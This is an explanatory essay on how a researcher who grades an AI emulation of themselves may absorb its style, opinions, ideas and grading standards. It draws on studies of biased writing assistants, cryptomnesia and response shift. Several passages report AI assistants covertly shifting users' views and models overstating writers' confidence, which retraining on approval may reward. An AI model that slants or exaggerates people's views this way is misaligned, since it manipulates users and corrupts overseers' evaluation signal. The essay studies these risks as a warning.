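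Results for longer periods conflict. *Comprehension priming in Chinese EFL learners' reflexive pronoun interpretation* reports an effect that disappeared after a week, but cites studies of children in which one effect lasted a week and another a month. It suggests that its own effect may have faded because participants saw only 15 example sentences. A researcher reviewing their own emulation would see far more than that, and if review rounds come every week or two, each could renew the influence before it wore off. None of these studies tested that much exposure, and second-language learners may be easier to influence than an experienced writer working in their own language.

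### The foreign part of an emulation's style

A good emulation already sounds mostly like the researcher, so it can shift the researcher's style only where the two styles differ.

Suppose an analyst tracks three marker words. The original and the emulation use "crux" equally often. The original often uses "plausibly", and the emulation uses it even more. The emulation also uses "underscore", which comes from the underlying model and which the original doesn't use at first. After ten review rounds, the original's rate for each word has moved a fifth of the way toward the emulation's. The numbers are invented and show uses per 10,000 words.

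| Marker word | Original before review | Emulation throughout | Original after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| crux | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| plausibly | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| underscore | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The differences add up to 10 before the review and 8 afterwards, so the measured gap in style has shrunk by a fifth, even though the emulation writes exactly as it did before. "Crux" contributes nothing to this change, however often the researcher reads it.

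Changes this small are hard to detect. If the original now writes "underscore" once per 10,000 words, and its uses fall at random, a 3,000-word memo has only about a one in four chance of containing the word. An analyst would need a large amount of the original's unassisted writing, from before and after, to tell such a change from noise.

The researcher being emulated may not notice the emulation's verbal tics either. The heavy users in the essay experiment could tell that the text was not in their voice, but a good emulation removes most of that warning. An extra "plausibly" looks natural in the work of somebody who already likes the word. Speakers seem to have backed away from "delve" partly because the press and social media had made it notorious, and one emulation's tics won't get that kind of publicity.

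People may also pick up a word more easily when they already know it. The participants in the picture game switched between familiar words, which takes less learning than adopting a new one. Likewise, a researcher whose emulation overuses "plausibly" only has to use a familiar word a little more often to pick up the habit.

Research on sentence structure gives some reason to expect the opposite. Resende and colleagues review several studies in which rarer structures influenced what people said next more than common ones did. By analogy, each reading of "underscore" might affect the original's later wording more than each reading of "plausibly" does, but the original is also more likely to notice and reject "underscore". No experiment appears to have settled this by varying how closely an AI text resembles the reader's own style.

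A researcher who starts writing "underscore" has lost very little, and organisers who care only about ideas could leave style out of the fidelity score. But once the word sounded normal to the original, it would no longer help them recognise the AI text in the blind judgment. Adopting "plausibly" is a further problem because the word expresses a degree of confidence. If the original now writes it where they would once have written "I doubt it", their opinion may have changed as well as their wording.

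## Opinions and ideas taken over from AI text

Experimenters can study opinions, which can't be counted like words, by asking people what they think after they have worked with an AI system that favours one side. Ideas taken over from AI text are harder to trace because people may sincerely remember them as their own.

### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media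 is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

Some of that difference came from people accepting text because it was convenient, so the survey they took afterwards is more informative. In it, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average answer moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 with the critical one. These shifts are small, but the task took about six minutes.

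Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a position can commit people to it. They could therefore compare groups but not track how any one person's opinions changed. A larger study by some of the same researchers filled this gap. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

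In one experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some had an autocomplete tool running on GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. Afterwards, their opinions on a five-point scale were nearly half a point closer to the position in the suggestions than those of people who had written without help.

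In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Their views shifted toward the assistant's, while the control group's did not. Stating an opinion weeks earlier evidently did not prevent the shift, so a frozen baseline can reveal a change in an original's views but probably won't prevent one.

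Few participants noticed the influence. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the social media experiment, only 10% of participants noticed the assistant's slant when it matched their own view, compared with 30% when it did not. A good emulation shares most of the researcher's views, which would usually make its slant harder for the researcher to notice, so asking them whether it has changed their mind would reveal little.

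Warning people about the assistant's bias did not help either. In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who got no warning. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, had expected the early warning to work, and she now wonders whether people need one alongside each suggestion. That would fit the trial with physicians in which traffic-light ratings of individual recommendations improved diagnoses. An original already knows that their emulation is imperfect, but that is only a general warning, much like the ones that failed.

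### Reading compared with co-writing

A researcher who rates an emulation's answers reads finished text, whereas most of these participants wrote their own text with suggestions appearing as they typed. The experiment on standardized testing included a group closer to the reviewer's position, who saw a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. The list affected opinions less than autocomplete did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant changes opinions partly by leading people to include its viewpoints in their own writing.

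This result is somewhat reassuring about review, but the two groups differed in more than one way. The list appeared once, before the writing, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly, as continuations of sentences the person had already begun. The suggestions' extra influence might come from the repetition, the timing or the act of writing.

Even the roughly 30% of people with autocomplete who accepted none of its words moved toward the position in its suggestions. They chose whether to accept anything, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure may be enough to shift attitudes.

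*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about reading. In one of its five studies, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each one. Paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than paragraphs that people had written alone. The full effect of reading an AI paragraph is presumably larger than this difference, so the figure cannot be compared with the half-point shift in the autocomplete experiment.

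The advantage rose to 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, for example by making them sound surer. When AI had changed the impression little, its paragraphs were no more persuasive than the human ones. An emulation that writes as cautiously as the researcher may therefore be no more persuasive to them than human writing, while one that overstates their confidence may be. But AI changed the impression most where the person's own paragraph was weak, so weaker human texts may explain part of the larger advantage.

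An original who reads an answer and rates it is doing something close to reading the fixed list. An original who rewrites a paragraph, or explains in writing what the emulation got right, is composing text around the emulation's points, much like someone using the autocomplete. If the autocomplete had more influence than the list because people were writing, corrections will change the original's views more than ratings will. Corrections are also more useful to the engineers, because they show what the emulation should have written.

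It is still unclear why writing matters, but Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They may infer their opinions from their own text, as they would infer somebody else's from that person's behaviour. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Only the last reason would apply fully to an original who reads and says nothing. However, approving an answer as one's own is also a small public act, and a person might later want to be consistent with it.

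### Judging ideas instead of having them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence arises during writing. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and replayed each session so that participants could say what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

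Standard accounts of writing start with people searching their memory for something to say. The interviewees began that way too, but whenever they paused for a second or two, a suggestion appeared and they stopped to read it. They then considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought about social media. Several said this took less effort. They still used their own experience, but mainly to support, adapt or answer a point the assistant had raised. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

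The participants accepted suggestions fairly easily. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because these did not contradict anything they wanted to say. Both felt free to choose, and in a sense they were, but they were choosing between points the assistant had supplied.

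In a fidelity check, the researcher has to judge whether they would have given the emulation's answer, including whether they would have raised its points at all. This is a stricter test than whether they agree with it. On a new question, they can easily end up judging only whether the answer seems right. Review also removes the stage at which the interviewees came up with their own points, unless the organisers ask for the researcher's answer first.

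Judging by the logs, the assistant's topics seem to have spread beyond the text people accepted. The odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were about 4 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. People's own choice of topic may explain part of this link, because the assistant continued whatever they were writing. Somebody who had begun to write about loneliness would have received suggestions about loneliness. But people were randomly assigned either a favourable or a critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about different topics.

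Suggestions still influenced people who disagreed with them. Two interviewees disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote counterarguments, so they were still writing about the assistant's topic. An original might likewise give the emulation a low mark for being too hopeful about one safeguard, then spend the afternoon thinking about that safeguard and never get to the one they would otherwise have started with. The emulation would have changed what they worked on without bringing their opinion of the safeguard closer to its own.

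### Approving a text that overstates one's view

Even people who have just written down their own opinion may approve a distorted version of it. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults responded to each of three political statements by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from one of those three responses, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

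People edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases. They preferred it to their own in 63%, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. On 100-point scales, raters who did not know that AI was involved judged the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the ones they had written alone.

When the researchers asked about such effects in general terms, the writers welcomed seeming clearer and better informed but mostly did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they approved paragraphs that did. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a notice about these distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that ignorance is not the main explanation, and that people accept some distortion for better prose. However,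 some people may still have missed the distortions, because a general notice may not help them spot one in a particular paragraph.

The main study recorded which text people endorsed but did not test whether their opinions changed afterwards, so it is not evidence of absorption. Its findings are still a problem for a fidelity score, which also records endorsement. An original who wrote "I doubt that this scheme would hold" might accept "this scheme will fail" as a crisper statement of the same view. The emulation would then get full marks for an answer that other researchers would read as a stronger claim.

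Cautious researchers would be the most exposed to this. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. The AI paragraphs made writers' confidence look more alike, but a good emulation has to reproduce how sure a particular researcher is about each claim.

The distortion is also hard to remove by training on people's approval. Röttger and colleagues first told the models to preserve the writer's stance, which had no significant effect. They then had the models write several versions of each paragraph and used a separately trained program to pick the one likely to distort the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration of writers' stances by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Engineers who retrain an emulation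 on the original's approval may therefore reward it for overstating the original's views.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

Besides consciously approving somebody else's idea, people can take one over without knowing it. The psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay developed the *source monitoring framework* to explain how people tell where a memory came from. In this account, people infer the source from qualities of the memory, such as what they saw or heard, where and when it happened, how they felt, and any trace of the mental effort of producing the idea. When these cues do not distinguish between sources, people rely on how familiar the idea is or how easily it comes to mind. They can therefore remember an idea well but be wrong about whose it was.

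Brown and Murphy produced such mistakes in the laboratory in 1989. According to an account quoted in The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had named. In both tasks, students gave other people's answers more often than chance would explain. Psychologists call this *unconscious plagiarism* or *cryptomnesia*. According to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

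People can also plagiarise from a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in four puzzles. They later tried to recall the words they had found and to find additional ones, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

In the two experiments of *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, improving ideas doubled the rate at which people later recalled others' ideas as their own. Participants first came up with ideas, then either imagined earlier ideas or improved them. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas and to think of new solutions to the same problems. It made no difference whether they had improved an idea for their own use or for an older adult's, so personal relevance does not explain the effect.

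*Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues that replaced the recall task with a test explicitly asking where each idea had come from. Even then, people who had improved others' ideas claimed them as their own too often, while people who had only imagined them did not. This is probably because improving an idea leaves a memory of mental effort much like the memory of inventing one. For the same reason, an original who repairs the emulation's conjecture is more likely to claim it later than one who only reads it.

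*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of memory with a chatbot. In the study, 184 people thought of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from themselves or from working with AI. The table compares their odds of being right with the odds for material they had produced entirely alone.

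| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Odds of naming the idea's source correctly | Odds of naming the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| With AI | Participant alone | 95% lower | 65% lower |
| Participant alone | With AI | 86% lower | 63% lower |
| With AI | With AI | Part of the loss recovered | Part of the loss recovered, still below baseline |

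When people are usually right, a percentage drop in their odds of being correct exaggerates the drop in how often they are correct. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people correctly identified 90% of the ideas they had produced and written up alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Odds 95% lower would be 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct, and odds 86% lower would be 1.26 to 1, or about 56% correct. A drop of this size could still turn a fairly reliable memory into a poor one.

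Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when it came from working with AI and they wrote about it alone. This case is also the closest match to an original who takes a conjecture from the emulation and develops it. Participants had to choose between themselves and the AI as the source, so a wrong answer about such an idea meant crediting it to themselves. When the idea was their own and the AI had helped with the sentence, a wrong answer meant crediting the idea to the AI. An original may also make mistakes in both directions, so simply assuming that the original claims too much would not correct for them.

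People also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. However, the task made remembering difficult, because participants produced 40 ideas of one to three words each in a single session, on problems they had no particular reason to care about. A researcher would probably be better at remembering the origin of a striking conjecture, but might not be better with a minor assumption or a useful distinction, which can also shape a research programme.

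### A conjecture read in March and proposed in September

Suppose that in March the emulation is asked about confinement and conjectures that a scheme that relies on several AI systems watching each other will fail once they share enough training data. The researcher it emulates has never written this. They judge the answer blind, give it a middling score and note that the problem is shared training methods more than shared data.

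In September, while planning a paper, it occurs to the original that systems with similar training will overlook the same things. They write a memo about it in their own words, with an example from their own work. An evaluator then finds the March conjecture in the emulation's earlier output and reports that the emulation predicted the original's idea six months in advance, which raises the emulation's fidelity score.

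That conclusion is wrong if the original had the idea only because they read it in March. The memo and the match are the same either way, and the original may be unable to tell whether they would have had the idea anyway. Their own work on the conjecture has removed some of the cues that it wasn't theirs. Blind judging makes the problem worse, because the original never learned that the conjecture came from the emulation and can at best remember having read it somewhere.

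In the laboratory, *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* found that improving an idea made people more likely to recall it as their own, but no more likely to offer it as a new idea. So the note in March may not have made the memo in September any more likely. The note would matter more if the evaluator asked the original in October whether the conjecture was theirs. The original would probably say yes and mean it, and the evaluator might take this as confirmation.

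How much the original trusts the source may also matter. In *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, Perfect, Field and Jones (2009) found that the credibility of an idea's source affects unconscious plagiarism separately from any work people do on the idea. The original may find a conjecture unusually credible if it sounds like them and fits their other views, even when they do not know who wrote it.

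A record of what the original has read would show that they saw a conjecture, but not that it influenced them. The evaluator also needs to know how often the original reaches the emulation's conjectures without seeing them. Suppose the emulation produces 100 conjectures, and the organisers show the original 50 of them, chosen at random, and hide the rest. Six months later, the original has proposed 10 of the shown conjectures and 4 of the hidden ones. Counting all the matches gives the emulation 14 successful predictions out of 100. The results for the hidden half suggest that the true rate is about 8 in 100, and that about 6 of the 10 matches among the shown conjectures came from reading them.

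This only works if the organisers plan it before the first review round, because they cannot hide a conjecture that the original has already read. In the University of Bayreuth's summary of their study, Zindulka and colleagues similarly advise documenting work from the start, because they consider it unrealistic to expect students to reconstruct their use of AI from memory. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the first idea was his. Such notes would protect an original's claim to the ideas they had before review, but would not settle who deserves credit for an idea that came to them six months later.

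### From online volunteers to a researcher

The people in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who spent one session with a generic assistant, on subjects outside their profession. A researcher reviewing their own emulation differs from them in some ways that make taking over its opinions and ideas more likely, and in others that make it less likely.

Firm opinions should protect the researcher from taking over the emulation's views. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because people's views on it are not too entrenched. Later experiments included harder subjects, such as the death penalty, and opinions still shifted, but probably few participants had spent years publicly defending a position on those subjects. A researcher who has argued for a decade that a certain kind of confinement fails is unlikely to change their mind because the emulation's answer is a little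 more hopeful. They are much less protected on new problems.

Expertise should also help, since the original can test an argument instead of judging it by how well it reads. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, some participants took polished sentences as a sign of knowledge, but a trained writer resisted the assistant throughout and even typed quickly to keep its suggestions from appearing. One writer is weak evidence, and the physicians and radiologists who followed wrong advice show that expertise protects only partially. Expertise may even make mistakes about ownership more common, because an expert can find something to improve in almost any conjecture.

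The experimenters had also set up their assistants to push in one direction. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. If an emulation is too hopeful in one answer and too gloomy in the next, the effects of its errors on the original's opinions may largely cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out if the errors lean toward the field's usual view, as they seem to in present imitations, because the errors would then gently push the original the same way in every round.

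The emulation's resemblance to the original probably strengthens the effect. In the interviews, agreement built trust. One participant read every suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began to accept them without reading to the end. Similarly, if an emulation has been right about the original fifty times, the original may accept its fifty-first answer without reading all of it. Resemblance also makes it harder to remember which source an idea came from. If the emulation reasons like the original and uses their favourite examples, its conjectures will feel familiar and come to mind easily, and people tend to take both as signs that an idea is their own.

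An emulation also has an authority that a generic assistant lacks. People can disagree with an assistant that claims fracking is safe. But if an emulation trained on everything a researcher has written gives an opinion in their name on a question they have never considered, they may wonder whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Accepting the opinion then feels more like self-knowledge than persuasion. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used an AI system that spoke as the participant.

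There is little evidence on whether these effects last. The opinion experiments measured people's views in the same session as the writing, so they cannot show whether the shifts persisted. Dolan notes that it remains unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, and whether repeated exposure would add to it. In the experiments on ideas, people were still confusing their own ideas with others' a week later. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some evidence on repeated exposure. Its participants judged over hundreds of trials whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and working with a biased AI made their own judgments more biased. However, judging faces at a glance is very different from forming an opinion about AI safety.

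The original can also keep an idea after forgetting that they read it. If their confidence in a confinement scheme rises from 30% to 38% and nothing reinforces the change, it may well drift back. But a conjecture they wrote up in a September memo will stay in their files, colleagues will respond to it, and the original will probably defend it. If engineers then add the memo to the archive used to train the next version of the emulation, that version will learn the conjecture as one of the original's own ideas.

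## Standards of judgment: how grading changes the grader

Reviewing an emulation can change the original's grading standards even if they adopt none of its opinions. Suppose the original was sure before the first review round that a certain confinement scheme fails, and is just as sure a year later. Early on, they gave 4 out of 10 to an emulated proof of this that skipped a step. Now they give a similar proof 7, because they have read so many proofs with skipped steps that a missing step no longer bothers them. The autocomplete experiments detected attitude shifts by asking people for their opinions, but asking the original about confinement would not reveal this change.

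### Criteria that people discover by grading

People often don't know what their standards are until they have something to grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, in *Who Validates the Validators?* The user lists what a good output needs, or accepts the tool's suggestions, and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine developers who used language models at work tried the tool on 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe each in a sentence.

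The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. For example, two developers had required the model to pick out proper nouns. At first they failed any output with one entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. Another developer said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" and had to rethink the rule about hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes listed "#Nike" as "Nike".

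A new criterion usually lowers later scores and a relaxed one raises them, so criteria drift can move a fidelity score either way. Relaxed criteria are the bigger worry, because the emulation's own output has then helped set the pass mark. Suppose the original researcher starts with the rule that every research plan must name a result that would make them abandon the project, and about 50% of the emulation's plans pass. Twenty plans later, the researcher also accepts plans from which a reader could infer such a result, and the pass rate rises to 80% with no change in the plans.

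The marks may not show how far an original's standards have drifted, because the original may grade to stay consistent with earlier marks. One developer twice marked an output as bad for this reason, without believing that it was.

The experiment is limited as evidence about review. Each developer spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, and no comparison group graded text written by people, which might have caused as much drift. The developers also had no settled standard for this task, whereas a researcher has judged proofs and plans for years. But few researchers have had to decide whether they would have written a given answer. They may not know whether to count a different proof of the same theorem, or an argument they would have reached only after a week's work. An original will probably settle such questions as they come up in the emulation's answers, much as the developers did. One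 developer thought EvalGen should have made everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That would help an original too, though if the emulation wrote the examples, it would still influence the criteria.

### Recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization

Medical researchers have more precise terms for changes of this kind. They often ask patients to rate their quality of life before and after treatment, and the comparison assumes that a rating means the same thing both times. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a model of how this assumption fails. They called the change in meaning *response shift* and divided it into three types.

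*Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal standard. Engineers can check a thermometer against a standard of known accuracy, but people who rate their own lives are their own standard, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out. The ends of the scale may come to seem more or less extreme to them, and the steps between may change in size. An original who now gives a 7 to the kind of proof that used to get a 4 has recalibrated. Recalibration can also make the original harsher. After reading a few exceptionally clean proofs by the emulation, the original may give only a 7 to a proof that would once have got a 9.

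*Reprioritization* is a change in how much weight someone gives each part of what they are judging. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, mentions two patients who completed the same questionnaire at 6 and 24 weeks and valued its contents differently the second time. Suppose the original researcher scores research plans on the importance of the question, which counts for 70% of the total, and the quality of the design, which counts for 30%. After reading many of the emulation's plans, which have tidy designs, the researcher might raise the weight of design to 60%.

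| Plan | Question | Design | Total when the question counts for 70% | Total when the design counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a colleague | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| By the emulation | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The original researcher still thinks the emulation's question is minor and the colleague's is important. They have not changed their mind about any part of either plan, but they now prefer the emulation's plan.

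*Reconceptualization* is a change in what a person takes the thing being judged to be. A patient who once thought of health as physical fitness may come to include being able to see friends. An original may start out believing that a good proof shows why a result is true. If the emulation's proofs are easy to check line by line but explain little, then after months of checking them the original may come to think of a good proof as one without errors, and give full marks to proofs they would once have called correct but unilluminating.

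Changes in a grader's standards are hard to tell apart from real changes in what is being graded. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients recovering from surgery whose later quality-of-life ratings improved less than they had expected. They may have been too hopeful, or they may have improved but also come to expect more of a good day. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. Similarly, an emulation's scores may rise because the emulation has improved or because the original researcher has become easier to please.

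*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* covers the *then-test*, a method in which patients look back after treatment and rate their earlier state again. Researchers take the difference between the old and new ratings of the same period as recalibration, but it also depends on how well patients remember that period. An emulation's old proofs still exist, so an original could grade them again without relying on memory.

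Organisers mix other people's answers into a blind review, and the scores for those answers would reveal some of these changes. If the original has become more lenient about everything, the colleague's answers will score higher too. Reprioritization is harder to spot because it can raise one score while lowering another. In the example above, the emulation's plan gains 1.5 points and the colleague's loses 1.5, which on a score sheet looks as if the emulation has overtaken the colleague.

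The research on response shift offers definitions more than evidence about review. *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* outlines Sprangers and Schwartz's model, in which the process begins with a person's state of health or a change in it, which matters far more to a person than reading proofs. Researchers also disagree about the terms. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* treats recalibration as a possible cause of response shift instead of a type of it. In that paper, response shift occurs when a real change in the thing being rated can't fully explain the change in the ratings. This definition suits a fidelity check well, because the organisers want to know how much of a rise in the score is due to improvement in the emulation.

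### Writers who learned that they had preferred the AI text

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) studied experts who judged imitations, which is closer to what an original does. The set-up was much like that of their experiment with Ginsburg on imitating well-known authors. The 28 writers compared one another's excerpts with AI ones without knowing which were which, and a majority of three judges decided each pair. The judges thought the human excerpt was better written in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only instructions and sample passages, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% after the models were fine-tuned.

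Judges with stable standards could have produced this reversal, because the AI text had changed. The evidence about standards comes from interviews with 21 of the writers a few weeks later. Before each interview, the writer received 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten, another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's.

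Some writers questioned the criteria they had used. One had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen what was easy over what was new. Others lost confidence in their taste or ability. A writer who had felt sure of an imitation of Roxane Gay now doubted their own command of language and decided to pay closer attention to sentence structure. Another, who regularly edits school essays and considered themselves good at spotting AI text, found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Several writers came to value writing more for the process or human experience behind it than for the quality of the text.

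That last response resembles reconceptualization, and it would make these writers harsher on AI text. The resolution to concentrate on sentence structure might make them more lenient, if the AI is best at writing fluent sentences. So even if the writers' standards changed, it is hard to say whether their scores would have risen or fallen.

The writers' standards may not have changed at all. They described their own reactions, and nobody had them judge new pairs afterwards. The prepared questions included a direct one about whether the discovery had affected their confidence in evaluating writing, which may have encouraged them to say that it had. The researchers had also picked only pairs that the AI had won, leaving out the many in which the writers had preferred the human excerpt.

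The interviews also took place after the writers learned that they had preferred AI text. They were reacting to that news, and reading the excerpts alone may not have had the same effect. Blind judging keeps this news from an original during a review round, but somebody will probably tell them eventually how often they mistook the emulation's answers for their own. That could unsettle them more than the news unsettled the writers, because they would have mistaken the AI for themselves. An original who no longer trusts their own taste might give the emulation the benefit of the doubt or become suspicious of every fluent answer, and either reaction would change the score.

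### A small bias passed to an AI system and back

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured people's judgments directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In their main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of the new sets it was shown.

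The bias probably grew because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, with 3% of them switched so that 53% were "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight excess of "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the answers are unrelated to the faces, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one. An emulation trained on an original's inconsistent ratings might exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

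Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces alongside the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their first answers show whether their judgment had changed, because they had not yet seen the network's answer to that set and so could not have been anchored by it. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over six blocks of 50 sets, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. This is carry-over, and it resembles recalibration, since people seem to have shifted the point at which they judged a crowd sad rather than happy.

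Human partners did not have this effect. People who had studied the first group's answers answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Their answers did not significantly bias the people who saw them. Glickman and Sharot also switched the labels to find out whether the network's answers or its reputation caused this difference.

| Source of the answers people saw | What people were told | "More sad" in first answers |
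|---|---|---|
| Neural network | An AI | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Neural network | Another participant | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people | An AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Other people | Another participant | Averaged 51.5%, with no significant rise |

People picked up bias from the network partly because its answers were more biased than other people's, and partly because they gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. When they disagreed with a partner they took for an AI, they changed their own answer about a third of the time, compared with 11 to 17% for a partner they took for a person. Blind judging hides which answers came from the AI, so it may reduce what a researcher learns from their emulation. But people still picked up about half of the bias when they thought the network was human.

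In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots on a screen went from left to right, again answering before they saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. After working with the correct one, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with the biased one, their estimates shifted about 2 points in its direction. The two effects were equally large relative to people's starting point, but people thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more. Originals may likewise admit more readily that an emulation has improved their judgment than that it has biased it.

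Unlike someone scoring a research plan, people in these tasks had no reasons to weigh, and the researchers did not test how long the bias lasted. The network was also trained on other people's answers, not those of the participants who picked up the bias. In an emulation project, the same person would supply the training data and review the output, so the emulated researcher might see an exaggerated version of their own leaning. They would have less reason to object to it than to a stranger's.

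### Losing practice at producing answers

Judging an answer and producing one are different skills, so a researcher who grades their own emulation could stay good at judging answers while losing some of their ability to produce them. The best-known evidence that working with AI might have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

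*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. It covered only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after adjustment for other factors.

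Since nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, the AI may not have caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, especially if doctors tended to use the AI for certain kinds of patients. Detection may also vary with the season or have been falling already, and two three-month periods are too short to rule out either.

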